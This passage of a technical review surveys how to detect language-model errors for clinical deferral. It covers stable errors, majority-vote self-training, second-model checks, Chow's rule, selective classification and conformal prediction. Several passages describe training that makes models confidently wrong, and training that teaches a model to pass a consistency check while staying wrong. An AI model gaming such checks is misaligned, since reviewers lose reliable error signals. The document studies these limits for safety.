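| Token probabilities, free-text answers, several runs | CoCoA |
| Text only, one run | Stated confidence for several candidate answers |
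| Text only, two to five runs | Average of agreement and stated confidence |
| Text only, multiple-choice, larger budget | The same average over reordered and reworded variants, with UF as an alternative |

How far the deployer can go beyond this depends on how much labelled data is available. With none, the scores can rank cases for review but are a poor guide to the risk of error. A few hundred labelled cases are enough to compare two or three signals roughly and fit a temperature. With more, the deployer could train a small model on several signals, as Testoni and Calixto did with their counts, and set some cases aside to test it. Statistical methods for setting a deferral threshold can use any of these scores.

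The easiest way to improve the clinic's eight-run design is to ask the model for a confidence number after each answer. The software can still defer every case where the runs disagree, and also defer unanimous cases whose average confidence falls below a level chosen in the pilot. If the pilot shows that this second rule finds few errors, the clinic can drop it without changing anything else.

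## Errors that survive every perturbation

Adding a confidence threshold to the eight-run check catches some of the wrong answers on which all eight runs agree. The model gives the remaining wrong answers consistently and confidently, so they look just like right ones. To find them, the clinic needs information beyond these replies, such as a second model's answer or the answer to a different question about the same fact.

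### How common they are

Tan and colleagues counted an error as stable if the model's answer at temperature zero was wrong and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as that answer. They tested five Qwen models (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four Llama models (1 to 70 billion) on trivia and science questions. Unstable errors became much rarer as model size increased, while stable errors held steady or became slightly more common.

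They then tested error detectors on four models, once with only unstable errors as the wrong answers and once with only stable ones. One detector, a *probe*, is a small classifier trained on labelled answers to predict errors from a model's internal activations. The table gives the range of AUROCs across models and datasets.

| Detector | Unstable errors | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
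| Average token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| Self-check, P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.79 |

The drop in the first row is the largest, but it follows mostly from how the team selected the errors. Samples agree on a stable error by definition, so nearly all stable errors have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible score. They can tie with correct answers but almost never score higher. Because a tie counts as half, the AUROC is about half the share of correct answers that are unanimous. If 90% of correct answers are unanimous, the AUROC is about 0.45.

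Token probability partly shares this problem, because an answer that a model gives 16 times out of 16 usually has a high probability. The self-check and the probes of the model's internal states are more informative because the selection did not use them. They detected some stable errors, but did worse on them than on unstable errors in every test.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Ding analysed runs by 53 graduate students, who drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. In 77% of cases on GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples, and 48% of those answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, it was confidently wrong for every student who asked, though usually only two or three students asked each question. The students wrote their own prompts, so these errors also survived some changes in wording.

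Ding also tested newer Claude models on 48 of the questions, with ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers and Haiku 4.5 on 43%. These rates are rough because the sample is small and some GPQA questions may have faulty answer keys. Opus 4.7's majority answers were right only 58% of the time, well below what such models usually score on GPQA, so the questions or the setup may have been unrepresentative.

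An error that persists when a model is asked the same question repeatedly may disappear when the answer options are reordered. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions twice, and GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same in all three orders for only 56% of the questions. A clinic that only repeats its questions will therefore classify more errors as stable than one that also reorders the options.

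### Why a model repeats the same mistake

Tan and colleagues leave the causes open, but suggest common misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) supports the first explanation. It asked models to predict the effects of policies, including some counter-intuitive ones. In one well-known experiment, for example, fining parents who collected their children late from day care increased lateness, though a fine might seem likely to reduce it. Models were right on that case only 39% of the time. On counter-intuitive cases where the policy had a clear effect, a majority vote over ten runs raised accuracy only from 69% to 71.9%, because the models kept giving the same wrong answer.

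A model can also know the relevant facts and fail to use them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidate answers, and separately asked about the two facts needed to decide. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got both facts right but chose the wrong candidate 19% of the time in its low-effort mode and 2.6% in its high-effort mode. If something in the question's content triggers this kind of shortcut, a faithful paraphrase will keep the trigger.

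*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a misleading detail to questions from a graduate economics exam and ran 38 models on them five times. The detail corrupted the models' reasoning, but their answers stayed consistent and their explanations coherent.

False premises cause a similar problem. Suppose a 12-year-old's record shows that she has taken a drug for 15 years, and the clinic asks a model for her total dose. Every faithful rewording repeats the impossible history, so a model that never questions it may calculate the same meaningless total each time.

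Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested four models on altered versions of 100 school mathematics problems. The two strongest, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept nearly all of their accuracy after paraphrasing, typing errors and changes of format. All four models noticed missing information in at least 92% of the problems that lacked it. But when problems had an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini flagged only 7% to 8% of them and usually did the arithmetic anyway. The small open model Phi-4-mini flagged 47%.

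These models are not recent, and Golsefid did not measure how often repeated answers to the impossible problems matched. But the result shows that passing a rewording test is weak evidence that a model will challenge a bad question. Asking the model in a separate prompt only whether the facts in a record can all be true at once would address this more directly.

Reasoning also makes a model's wrong answers more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) used two Qwen3 models that let users switch reasoning on or off without changing the model. He drew eight answers to each question and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. For example, if four wrong answers are B and two are C, seven of the 15 possible pairs match, or 47%.

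This rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons (two models on five sets of questions), typically by about 13 percentage points. For the larger model on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions, it rose from 59% to 77%. The pattern held when Althoubi compared only questions that both versions got wrong at least twice. But the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were correct also fell with reasoning, from 37% to 14%. A clinic would still want the reasoning mode because it is more accurate, but should expect disagreement to reveal a smaller share of its errors.

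### Training a model to agree with itself

Some training methods treat a model's majority answer as correct, so they need no answer key. The model answers a question several times, and training rewards the answers that match the majority, which makes them more likely. If a model gives a wrong answer 55% of the time and the right one 45%, and each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer, the model will give the wrong answer about 71% of the time after one round.

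| Rounds of training | Wrong answer | Right answer | Chance that eight samples all give the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 45% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 83% | 17% | 23% |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | 67% |
| 6 | 99% | 1% | 90% |

The majority answer is wrong throughout. Before training, a rule that defers on any disagreement would almost always send this case to a person. After six rounds of training, it would release the wrong answer 90% of the time.

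*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that with this kind of reward, the probability of the model's initially favoured answer approaches 1, even if that answer is wrong. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on competition mathematics. Agreement rose much faster than in training on the true answers, without a matching gain in accuracy. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on majority votes learned to put the same incorrect answer in its final-answer box.

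Adding randomness is not enough to prevent this. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a higher sampling temperature changes how fast the model settles on one answer but not whether it does. The paper also proves that encouraging variety equally across all answers can keep the right answer among the samples but cannot overturn a wrong majority.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that models given this training can improve at first and collapse later. Where the majority answer is right, the training makes it more stable and reduces needless deferrals. A falling flip rate could mean that the model has improved or that its mistakes have become stable, so a developer should measure the error rate among unanimous answers on labelled cases before and after training.

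### Removing evidence that should matter

A model can also give steady answers because it ignores the evidence. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays in the original wording and five paraphrases, then repeated the original question without the X-ray. They classed an answer as "dangerous" if it stayed the same in every wording and without the image.

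The table shows results for two models, MedGemma and LLaVA-RAD, on two collections of X-rays. Each model was tested with and without fine-tuning for consistency under paraphrase. For MedGemma, the fine-tuning changed either a few layers or all of them.

| Model | Flip rate, MIMIC-CXR | "Dangerous", MIMIC-CXR | Flip rate, PadChest | "Dangerous", PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, untuned | 42.9% | 25.5% | 81.7% | 9.1% |
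| MedGemma, few layers tuned | 20.4% | 58.2% | 43.6% | 53.8% |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | 4.1% | 78.6% | 23.8% | 60.7% |
| LLaVA-RAD, untuned | 30.8% | 65.4% | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| LLaVA-RAD, tuned | 21.8% | 56.4% | 25.4% | 44.7% |

On PadChest, untuned LLaVA-RAD had a flip rate of 1.5%, so it would pass almost any rewording test. Yet 98.5% of its answers were "dangerous", meaning that they were steady under rewording and also stayed the same without the X-ray. Across the ten model-dataset pairs, the flip rate and the "dangerous" share had a correlation of −0.89. Part of this correlation is built in, because an answer that flips cannot count as "dangerous". But the correlation is still about −0.83 if we count every answer that stayed the same without the image, whether or not it was steady under rewording.

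The 98.5% figure should be compared with a baseline of 81%, because the right answer to 81% of the PadChest questions is "yes". A model that read every X-ray correctly, but guessed "yes" when it had no image, would keep 81% of its answers when the X-rays were removed. All of those answers would count as "dangerous" even though it had read the X-rays correctly. LLaVA-RAD is above that baseline, but by much less than the raw figure suggests. Its accuracy of 82.6% is a clearer warning, because always answering "yes" would score 81%.

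The test is also strict, because it counts only a switch between "yes" and "no". Removing the X-ray shifted LLaVA-RAD's probabilities, but rarely enough to change the answer. As a second check, the pair replaced each X-ray with random ones from the same data. Depending on the model and dataset, 78% to 97% of the "dangerous" answers stayed the same, compared with 26% to 77% of the steady answers that had changed without the image.

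The test is better for rating a model than for deciding which cases to defer. With only a few layers tuned, MedGemma was correct on 99.6% of its "dangerous" answers on PadChest, compared with 26.1% of its steady answers that depended on the image. Deferring the "dangerous" answers would therefore send staff almost only correct ones. Label imbalance explains much of this, but the 26.1% accuracy also suggests that the model read the images badly.

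Fine-tuning for consistency raised MedGemma's "dangerous" share on both datasets, probably because a model can easily give steady answers by ignoring the image. LLaVA-RAD's dangerous share fell after tuning, although its flip rate on PadChest rose. The effect depends on the model, so developers should measure both the dangerous share and the flip rate after tuning.

A clinic can run a similar test on text. In the earlier strep throat question, deleting the patient's penicillin allergy makes penicillin V the right answer. A model that recommends penicillin V either way has probably ignored the allergy. Someone has to specify in advance which details should change the answer, which is practical for allergies or kidney function but not for every fact in a long record.

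### Asking a different model

A second model may not share the first one's mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, start with the disagreement within one model's answers and add a term for how much more they differ from other models' answers. The sum simplifies to:

uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and the other models' answers

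If one model always answers G12D and the others always answer G12C, the first model's answers are consistent, but the uncertainty is close to 1.

The team compared drawing ten samples per question from one model with drawing two from each of five small models. Using five models gave a higher average AUROC on all ten datasets, with the largest gain, 0.15, on questions that require combining several facts. Cross-model disagreement was most useful where a model's own answers agreed. Among the 5% of cases with the most consistent answers, wrong answers differed from the other models' answers significantly more than right ones did.

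The method also raised AUROC for larger commercial models on short factual questions, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On TruthfulQA, however, accuracy at 80% coverage fell from 75% to 73%. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the weak results there to questions that can have several valid answers, but different models may also share the misconceptions that TruthfulQA targets.

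The rate at which models share errors depends on which questions are counted. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had a stable error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The first figure includes questions that the second model answered correctly, while the second figure covers only wrong answers. If a second model were wrong on 11% of the first one's errors and chose the same wrong option in 87% of those cases, the overlap would also be about 9.6%.

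Models from different companies share errors too. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the same 14 of Ding's questions wrong, and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Their general preferences for certain wrong options would explain only about five matches. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more on wrong answers when they come from the same developer and when both are more accurate. More accurate models may therefore be less useful as checks on one another than their accuracy suggests.

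The chance that two models make the same error depends on how accurate they are as well as how alike they are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and give this formula for how often two models both accept a false one:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both models are wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 1% of claims. With a correlation of 0.36, they are both wrong on 4.2%, so the second model misses 42% of the first one's errors.

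In one set of tests, which used classifiers on the models' internal states, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and a second type of classifier showed no improvement. Choosing a second model from a different family is reasonable, but a deployer should first look for an accurate second model and test the pair on labelled cases.

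A second model is more useful for flagging possible errors than for voting on the answer. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer for at most 1.6%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models tested were wrong on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, but that none of 130 GPQA questions was missed by all 52 models given them. Requiring so many models to agree would also defer many right answers.

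One extra model would give the clinic a more modest benefit. In the earlier example, the weaker model gave 800 unanimous answers, of which 40 were wrong. Suppose a second model contradicts 5% of the 760 right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, which is close to the rate at which disagreement exposed errors in the tests by Gorbett and colleagues. The clinic would defer another 54 cases, including 16 errors, and its selective error would fall from 5% to 3.2%. This would take 800 extra queries, one for each unanimous answer, and the clinic would still accept 24 wrong answers.

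### Reading a second model's internal states

Instead of asking a second model for its own answer, software can give it the first model's answer and use a probe to read its internal activations. Tan and colleagues combined this probe with one on the first model:

error score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

The weight λ was chosen on labelled data. For stable errors, the average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes were trained on the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they were trained on the other dataset. Larger second models helped more. In one test with answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 0.87, and combining it with the first model's probe raised the score to 0.88.

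Most of the benefit in that test therefore came from the larger model. This helps a clinic whose vendor hides its model's internals, because the clinic can run the probe on an open model it controls. Checking each answer takes only one pass through that model and generates no new text, but training the probe requires labelled cases.

The results from Gorbett and colleagues also favour using the better model alone over combining two. They trained a classifier on both models' activations to find false claims that both had accepted. It had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets, slightly below that of a classifier using only the better model's activations. On new datasets, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66. A hospital should not assume that a classifier trained on trivia, or even on another department's cases, will find stable errors in its own cases.

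### Asking related questions

A model may answer one question incorrectly but correctly answer another that requires the same knowledge. Suppose a model always answers "KRAS G12D" when asked what sotorasib targets. It might still list sotorasib when asked which drugs target KRAS G12C. The two replies conflict, although the questions are not paraphrases because they have different answers.

Feng, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, built a method called DiverseAgentEntropy on this idea:

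1. The model writes related questions that require the same fact as the original.
2. Five sessions of the model each answer a different question, and the software works out what each reply implies for the original one.
3. Sessions that disagree see each other's question and answer, one pair at a time, and may revise their own.
4. The software computes the entropy of the final answers, giving less weight to sessions that changed their answer often.

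On a mix of factual questions, the method's AUROC was 0.833 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 0.713 for Llama 3 70B, compared with 0.792 and 0.694 for semantic entropy. The gain was larger on questions about recent facts, where the method reached 0.836 with Claude and the best other method reached 0.719. Removing either the related questions or the exchange between sessions made the results worse.

Differences in setup may explain why exchanging answers helped in Feng and colleagues' study, while consultation weakened the signal in Nguyen Van and colleagues' study. Nguyen Van and colleagues' agents all started from the same question and read a summary of everyone's analysis. Feng and colleagues gave each session a different question, and found that one-to-one exchanges worked better than showing every session all the answers. The earlier advice to record each session's first answer still applies.

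Related questions help most when the model has the right knowledge but fails to use it. Feng and colleagues also examined 50 questions whose answers the model did not know. The sessions ended with "I don't know" in 54% of cases and without agreement in 36%, but in 10% they ended with agreement on a wrong answer. The method also takes more computation than repeated sampling because the model may answer several times in each session.

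A related check that takes less work is to ask the model about the opposite claim. If it accepts both "azithromycin is safe for this patient" and "azithromycin is not safe for this patient", one of its answers must be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs to find, without labels, errors that two models share. After correcting for the models' tendency to say "yes", they found this contradiction for 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset.

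The remaining shared errors were harder to find. In many of them, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so neither model contradicted itself. Gorbett and colleagues warn that a system trained to answer opposite claims consistently will rarely contradict itself, even when it is wrong. Developers who use opposite claims as a check should therefore avoid training the model to pass it.

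## Setting the deferral threshold: selective classification and conformal prediction

A clinic can score its cases by agreement, stated confidence, a second model's answer or a mix of these, but it still needs a rule for turning the score into a decision. Chow's rule sets the threshold by weighing the harm of an error against the harm of a deferral, selective classification sets it from a target error rate, and conformal prediction turns the score into a set of plausible answers. These methods work with any score but don't improve it, so a stable error that scores as well as a right answer will pass under any of them.

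### What an error costs and what a review costs

Chow's rule, from papers published in 1957 and 1970, is to defer when releasing the answer has a higher expected loss than deferring. In the simplest version, an error has a loss of 1 and a deferral has a loss of *c*, so the software releases an answer only if its chance of being right is above 1 − *c*. With a *c* of 0.2, the threshold is 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that chances of 88% and 96% then lead to the same decision. The score has to be accurate near the threshold but can be rough elsewhere.

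When a case goes to a person, the cost of deferring includes that person's mistakes. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) works with a version of Chow's rule that covers both the expert's errors and a charge for each deferral. In its plainest form, the clinic should defer when:

p > c/L + e

Here *p* is the chance that the model is wrong, *e* is the chance that the reviewer is wrong, *c* is the cost of a review and *L* is the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a review costs $20, a wrong answer costs $1,000 on average, and reviewers get 4% of cases wrong. The threshold is then 0.02 + 0.04, or 6%. The weaker model in the earlier example was wrong on 5% of its unanimous answers and 30% of the others, so the clinic should release the unanimous answers and defer the rest.

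If a wrong answer costs $10,000 instead, the threshold falls to 4.2%, and even the unanimous answers should go to a person, so the clinic would have no use for this model on such questions. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and argues that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold when the stakes change. However high the stakes, the threshold never drops below *e*, because it makes no sense to send a case to someone more likely than the model to get it wrong.

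The reviewer's error rate, *e*, is easy to underestimate because deferred cases tend to be hard for people too, so the clinic should measure it on those cases. The rate may also depend on what the reviewer sees, since erroneous model suggestions made physicians less accurate in the trial. Deferral costs also differ between cases. For example, a review at 3 a.m. may have a far higher deferral cost than one at noon. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a separate deferral cost for each case.

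### When reviewers run out of time

The table divides the weaker model's 1,000 cases by how many of eight answers matched. The split among the unstable cases is invented, but the totals match the earlier example. The last column is the expected saving from deferring one case, which is $1,000 × *p*, minus $60 for the review and the reviewer's errors.

| Matching answers | Cases | Wrong | Share wrong | Saving per deferral |
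|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | 800 | 40 | 5% | −$10 |
| Seven | 80 | 12 | 15% | $90 |
| Five or six | 70 | 21 | 30% | $240 |
| Four or fewer | 50 | 27 | 54% | $480 |

Chow's rule defers the last three groups, which hold 200 cases. If staff can review only 120, they should take the last two groups, and the software has to release the 80 cases with seven matching answers. Selective error then rises from 5% to 5.9%. The shortage costs the clinic 80 × $90, or $7,200 per 1,000 cases. The clinic can compare this with the cost of hiring another reviewer.

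When stakes vary, staff should rank cases by expected saving instead of by chance of error. A case with a 15% chance of a $5,000 error has an expected saving of $530, so it should come before a case with a 54% chance of a $1,000 error.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a formal version of this approach, which minimises total cost while keeping the share of deferred cases under a limit. It also objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which never happens in practice. In a small pilot of 300 cases, for example, only about 24 would have seven matching answers. If four of those were wrong, the true error rate for the group could be anywhere from 5% to 37%, so the pilot could not establish whether it is above or below the clinic's 6% threshold.

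### Certifying an error rate

It can also be hard to quantify how bad a deferral is. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a car's autopilot handing control back to the driver. In the paper's method, the user instead sets a target for selective error, and the algorithm looks for the threshold that meets it with the highest coverage.

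Anyone reporting the result has to give both the share of questions the model answers and its accuracy on them. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%, so the first model's higher accuracy doesn't show that it is safer.

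A low error rate in a pilot could be luck, so Geifman and El-Yaniv calculate an upper bound for the true rate. Suppose the software released *m* answers in the pilot and *k* were wrong. The bound is the value of *b* that solves:

Σ C(m, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

The left side is the chance of seeing *k* or fewer mistakes if the true error rate is *b*. With a δ of 0.05, the clinic can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *b*. If there were no mistakes, the equation becomes (1 − b)ᵐ = δ. To certify an error rate of at most 1%, the clinic then needs 0.99ᵐ ≤ 0.05, which requires at least 299 answered cases.

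| Mistakes in the pilot | Answered cases needed to certify 1% | Needed to certify 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59 |
| 1 | 473 | 93 |
| 2 | 628 | 124 |

The 299 cases must all be ones the system answers, so at 80% coverage the clinic would have to label 374 cases. Even a very good system can fail the test. If its true selective error is 0.2%, it has only a 55% chance of answering all 299 without a mistake.

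A clinic has no realistic chance of certifying a 1% error rate for the weaker model, because 5% of the model's unanimous answers are wrong. In a pilot of 300 cases, the model would give about 240 unanimous answers, 12 of them wrong. The clinic's best estimate of the error rate would be 5%, but the upper bound it could guarantee would be about 8%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Their network misclassified about 6.5% of the images when it answered every one. They set a target error rate of 2%, to be met with 99.9% confidence, and used about 5,000 labelled images to choose the threshold. On new images, the network answered 84.7% and got 1.5% of those wrong.

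### The price of trying several thresholds

The figure of 299 applies only if the clinic fixed the threshold before it looked at the results. If it tries three thresholds and keeps whichever passes, each one has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the overall chance can approach 15%. The standard correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With three thresholds, each must pass at 0.05/3, so the clinic needs 408 answered cases without a mistake instead of 299.

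Geifman and El-Yaniv's method sorts the labelled cases by score and searches for the best threshold by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. With 1,000 labelled cases, this takes ten tests. Each test uses a δ of 0.005 and needs 528 answered cases without a mistake to certify an error rate of at most 1%. The number of cases needed grows slowly with the number of tests, and is less than twice as large for ten tests as for one.

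A clinic can avoid the correction by splitting its pilot data in half. It chooses a threshold on one half, using any method, and certifies that threshold on the other half. The second half needs at least 299 answered cases.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) criticise the halving search because it may not find a threshold that meets the target. The search assumes that a stricter threshold means a lower error rate among the released answers, which isn't always true. If 100 released answers include ten mistakes, and a stricter threshold removes 20 right answers and no wrong ones, the selective error rises from 10% to 12.5%. Something similar happened with BioMistral, whose most consistent answers were less accurate than its average.

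The criticism is correct but less serious than it might seem, because the method also returns a bound for whichever threshold it ends on, and that bound is valid even when it is above the target. The clinic has to check the bound rather than assume the search succeeded.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, rather than deciding whether to release a single answer. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023), an early application to language models, compares such a set to a differential diagnosis, a doctor's list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms.

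The split version sets some labelled cases aside for calibration. It needs only sampled answers, as *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (2025) shows:

1. Run the variants of each labelled case, and score the true answer as 1 minus its share of the variants. A true answer that six of eight variants gave scores 0.25.
2. Choose a miss rate α, and sort the *n* scores from smallest to largest.
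3. Take the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new case, score every option in the same way and put each option that scores no higher than the cut-off into the set.

With 99 labelled cases and a miss rate of 10%, the position is 0.9 × 100, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.75, an option enters the set when at least two of eight variants chose it. In the sotorasib case, G12C scores 0.25, G12D scores 0.75 and the other two options score 1, so the set contains G12C and G12D. The clinic could release an answer when the set contains one option and defer when it contains more.

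The method works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, the score of its true answer is equally likely to take any position when all 100 scores are ranked. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The same-source assumption, called exchangeability, fails when the cases change after calibration. The argument holds even if the model or the score is bad, but a bad score produces larger sets.

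Sometimes the sets become too large to be useful. Suppose the true answer never appears among the variants in ten of the 99 labelled cases. Those ten cases score 1 and take positions 90 to 99, so the cut-off is 1. Because no option can score above 1, every set contains every option. The sets always include the right answer, which more than meets the guarantee, but they give the clinic no information.

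Stable errors make it likely that prediction sets will contain every answer option. In Wang and colleagues' MedQA results, all eight samples gave the same wrong answer on about 7.9% of the questions, so the correct answer never appeared among them. A clinic that asked for a 5% miss rate using a score based on these samples would get sets containing every option, however many cases it labelled.

*Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that frequency scores kept the miss rate within various targets. But the collapse described above also keeps the miss rate within its target, so such results mean little without the set sizes.

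### Set coverage is not the error rate of released answers

A set coverage of 90% means the sets contain the right answer in 90% of cases, including those the clinic defers. It doesn't mean that 90% of the released answers are right. Suppose 600 of 1,000 cases have one option in their set and the clinic releases those answers. The sets may miss the right answer in 100 of the 1,000 cases. A one-option set can miss the right answer more easily than a set of three, so most of those misses will probably be among the released answers. If all of them are, the selective error is 100/600, or 16.7%.

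The average can also hide differences between groups of patients. Testoni and Calixto built their conformal sets by drawing 20 answers per question, shuffling the options each time. The sets for OpenBioLLM, the medical version of Llama, met the 90% target overall, but they contained the right answer for 92.4% of cardiology questions and only 86.2% of infectious disease questions. With at most 145 questions per specialty, a gap of this size could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 70B missed the target overall and in all six specialties.

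### Controlling the errors that get out

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues adapt conformal methods to the decision to answer or abstain. Their model, a version of Google's Gemini Pro, answers once at temperature zero and ten more times at 0.9, and then judges how many of the ten answers match the first. The software abstains if the count is below a threshold. To set it, they take the lowest threshold at which:

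(wrong answers released in the pilot + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 299 labelled cases and an α of 5%, the model may release up to 14 wrong answers in the pilot. In one study, the proposed method abstained about as often as one based on token probabilities on trivia questions, but much less often on a dataset with longer answers.

This rule limits wrong answers released as a share of all cases, including deferred ones. The weaker model's 40 stable errors are 4% of its 1,000 cases, but its selective error is 5% because it releases only 800 answers. The gap grows as coverage falls. At 50% coverage, a limit of 5% of all cases allows a selective error of 10%. A clinic with a target for selective error should multiply it by the expected coverage to set the limit, then check the result on separate cases.

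This choice of share meets the condition required by conformal risk control, the general method behind the formula, because a stricter threshold can only reduce the number of wrong answers released. The guarantee requires adding just one extra error to the count. But it holds on average over all the pilots the clinic might have run, and a single unlucky pilot can produce a threshold that does worse.

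To protect against an unlucky pilot, the clinic needs a bound that holds with high probability. The simplest, Hoeffding's bound, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed rate. For 299 cases and 95% confidence, this adds 7.1 percentage points, so the clinic could not certify a 5% limit even if the pilot had no released errors. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use tighter bounds designed for yes-or-no outcomes, and the exact binomial calculation from selective classification serves the same purpose.

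These guarantees also depend on how the clinic decides which pilot answers were right, and software often makes that decision for free-text answers. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 pairs of model answer and reference answer by hand on the dataset with longer answers. One standard measure of word overlap misjudged 45 of the pairs, and another misjudged 13. Asking the model to rate the similarity from 1 to 10, with a cut-off of 7, misjudged four. The researchers then add the possible grading error to the measured error rate, so a measured rate of 5% could mean a true rate of up to about 10%.

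*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) aims to control selective error directly. With a target of α, each released wrong answer adds 1 − α to a running total, each released right answer subtracts α, and deferred cases add nothing. The selective error is at or below the target exactly when the total is zero or less. At a target of 15%, one wrong answer adds 0.85 and each right answer subtracts 0.15, so it takes six right answers to offset one wrong one.

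The standard proof doesn't apply because the total can go up or down as the threshold gets stricter. Deferring a right answer, for example, removes a subtraction and so raises the total. Lin and Dong add a small safety margin and accept a threshold only if the stricter ones also pass. Even so, they can prove only that the error rate approaches the target as the pilot grows, with no guarantee for a pilot of any particular size.

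In tests with two small open models, the method had an average selective error of 13.8% and average coverage of 58.7% on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Coverage was about seven percentage points lower with a method using Hoeffding's bound. Because these are averages, the error in some runs may have exceeded the 15% target, and that target would be far too loose for most clinical uses.

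For a firmer guarantee, *COIN* (2025) computes an upper bound on selective error at each threshold, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv do, and picks the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the target. It works with scores from either sampled answers or token probabilities. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers guarantees on both how often the model answers and how often it is right. The method uses the model's internal representations, which most vendors hide, to measure how much the model's knowledge shaped a reply. Of the answers it released, 75% were correct.

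A clinic can also tune a threshold on held-out cases without claiming a formal guarantee, which may be enough for a low-stakes task. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its threshold this way and states that it claims no conformal guarantee.

### MedAbstain: sets and abstention on medical questions

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested conformal prediction on about 2,000 medical exam questions, half from MedQA and half from AMBOSS, a private collection. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, has four versions of each question: the original, one with an extra option to abstain, one from which a language model removed the most important fact, and one with both changes. They scored options by token probability, calibrated on 30% of the questions, and aimed for 90% set coverage on the rest.

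They conclude that offering the option to abstain raised uncertainty far more than removing information did. That was the typical pattern across their models, but two of the strongest showed the reverse on MedQA when asked for a direct answer:

| Version of the question | GPT-4.1 accuracy | Options per set | GPT-4o accuracy | Options per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.1% | 1.94 | 67.7% | 2.54 |
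| Option to abstain added | 80.0% | 2.05 | 66.0% | 2.95 |
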